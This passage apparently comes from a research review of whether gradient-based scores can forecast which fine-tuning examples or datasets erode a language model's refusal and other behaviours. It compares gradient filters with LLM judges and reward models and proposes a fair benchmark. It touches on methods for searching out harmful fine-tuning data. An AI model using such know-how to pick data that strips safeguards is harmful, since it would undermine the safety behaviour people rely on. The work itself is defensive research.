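There is some direct evidence that gradients add information when ranking individual examples. On Tulu 3, Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter beat a language model that judged each example's text, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* ordered groups of examples more reliably than a reward model did. Both results concern the loss of refusal. There is less evidence about forecasts for whole datasets. Chen and colleagues mention influence estimates only as future work, and the teams of Ye, Hunter and Mukherjee did not compare their forecasters with a gradient score.

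Ye and colleagues' collection would be a good place to start. The datasets are short and the model they target has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a researcher could calculate the first-step forecast for every dataset and all eight behaviours with modest compute. One of the four search methods used a similar one-step gradient score to choose examples, and it regularly found datasets that worked. This is encouraging for gradient forecasts, but it would give them an unfair advantage on the datasets that method found. A fair test would leave those datasets out and compare the gradients with a language-model reader, a system prompt and the model's average drift.
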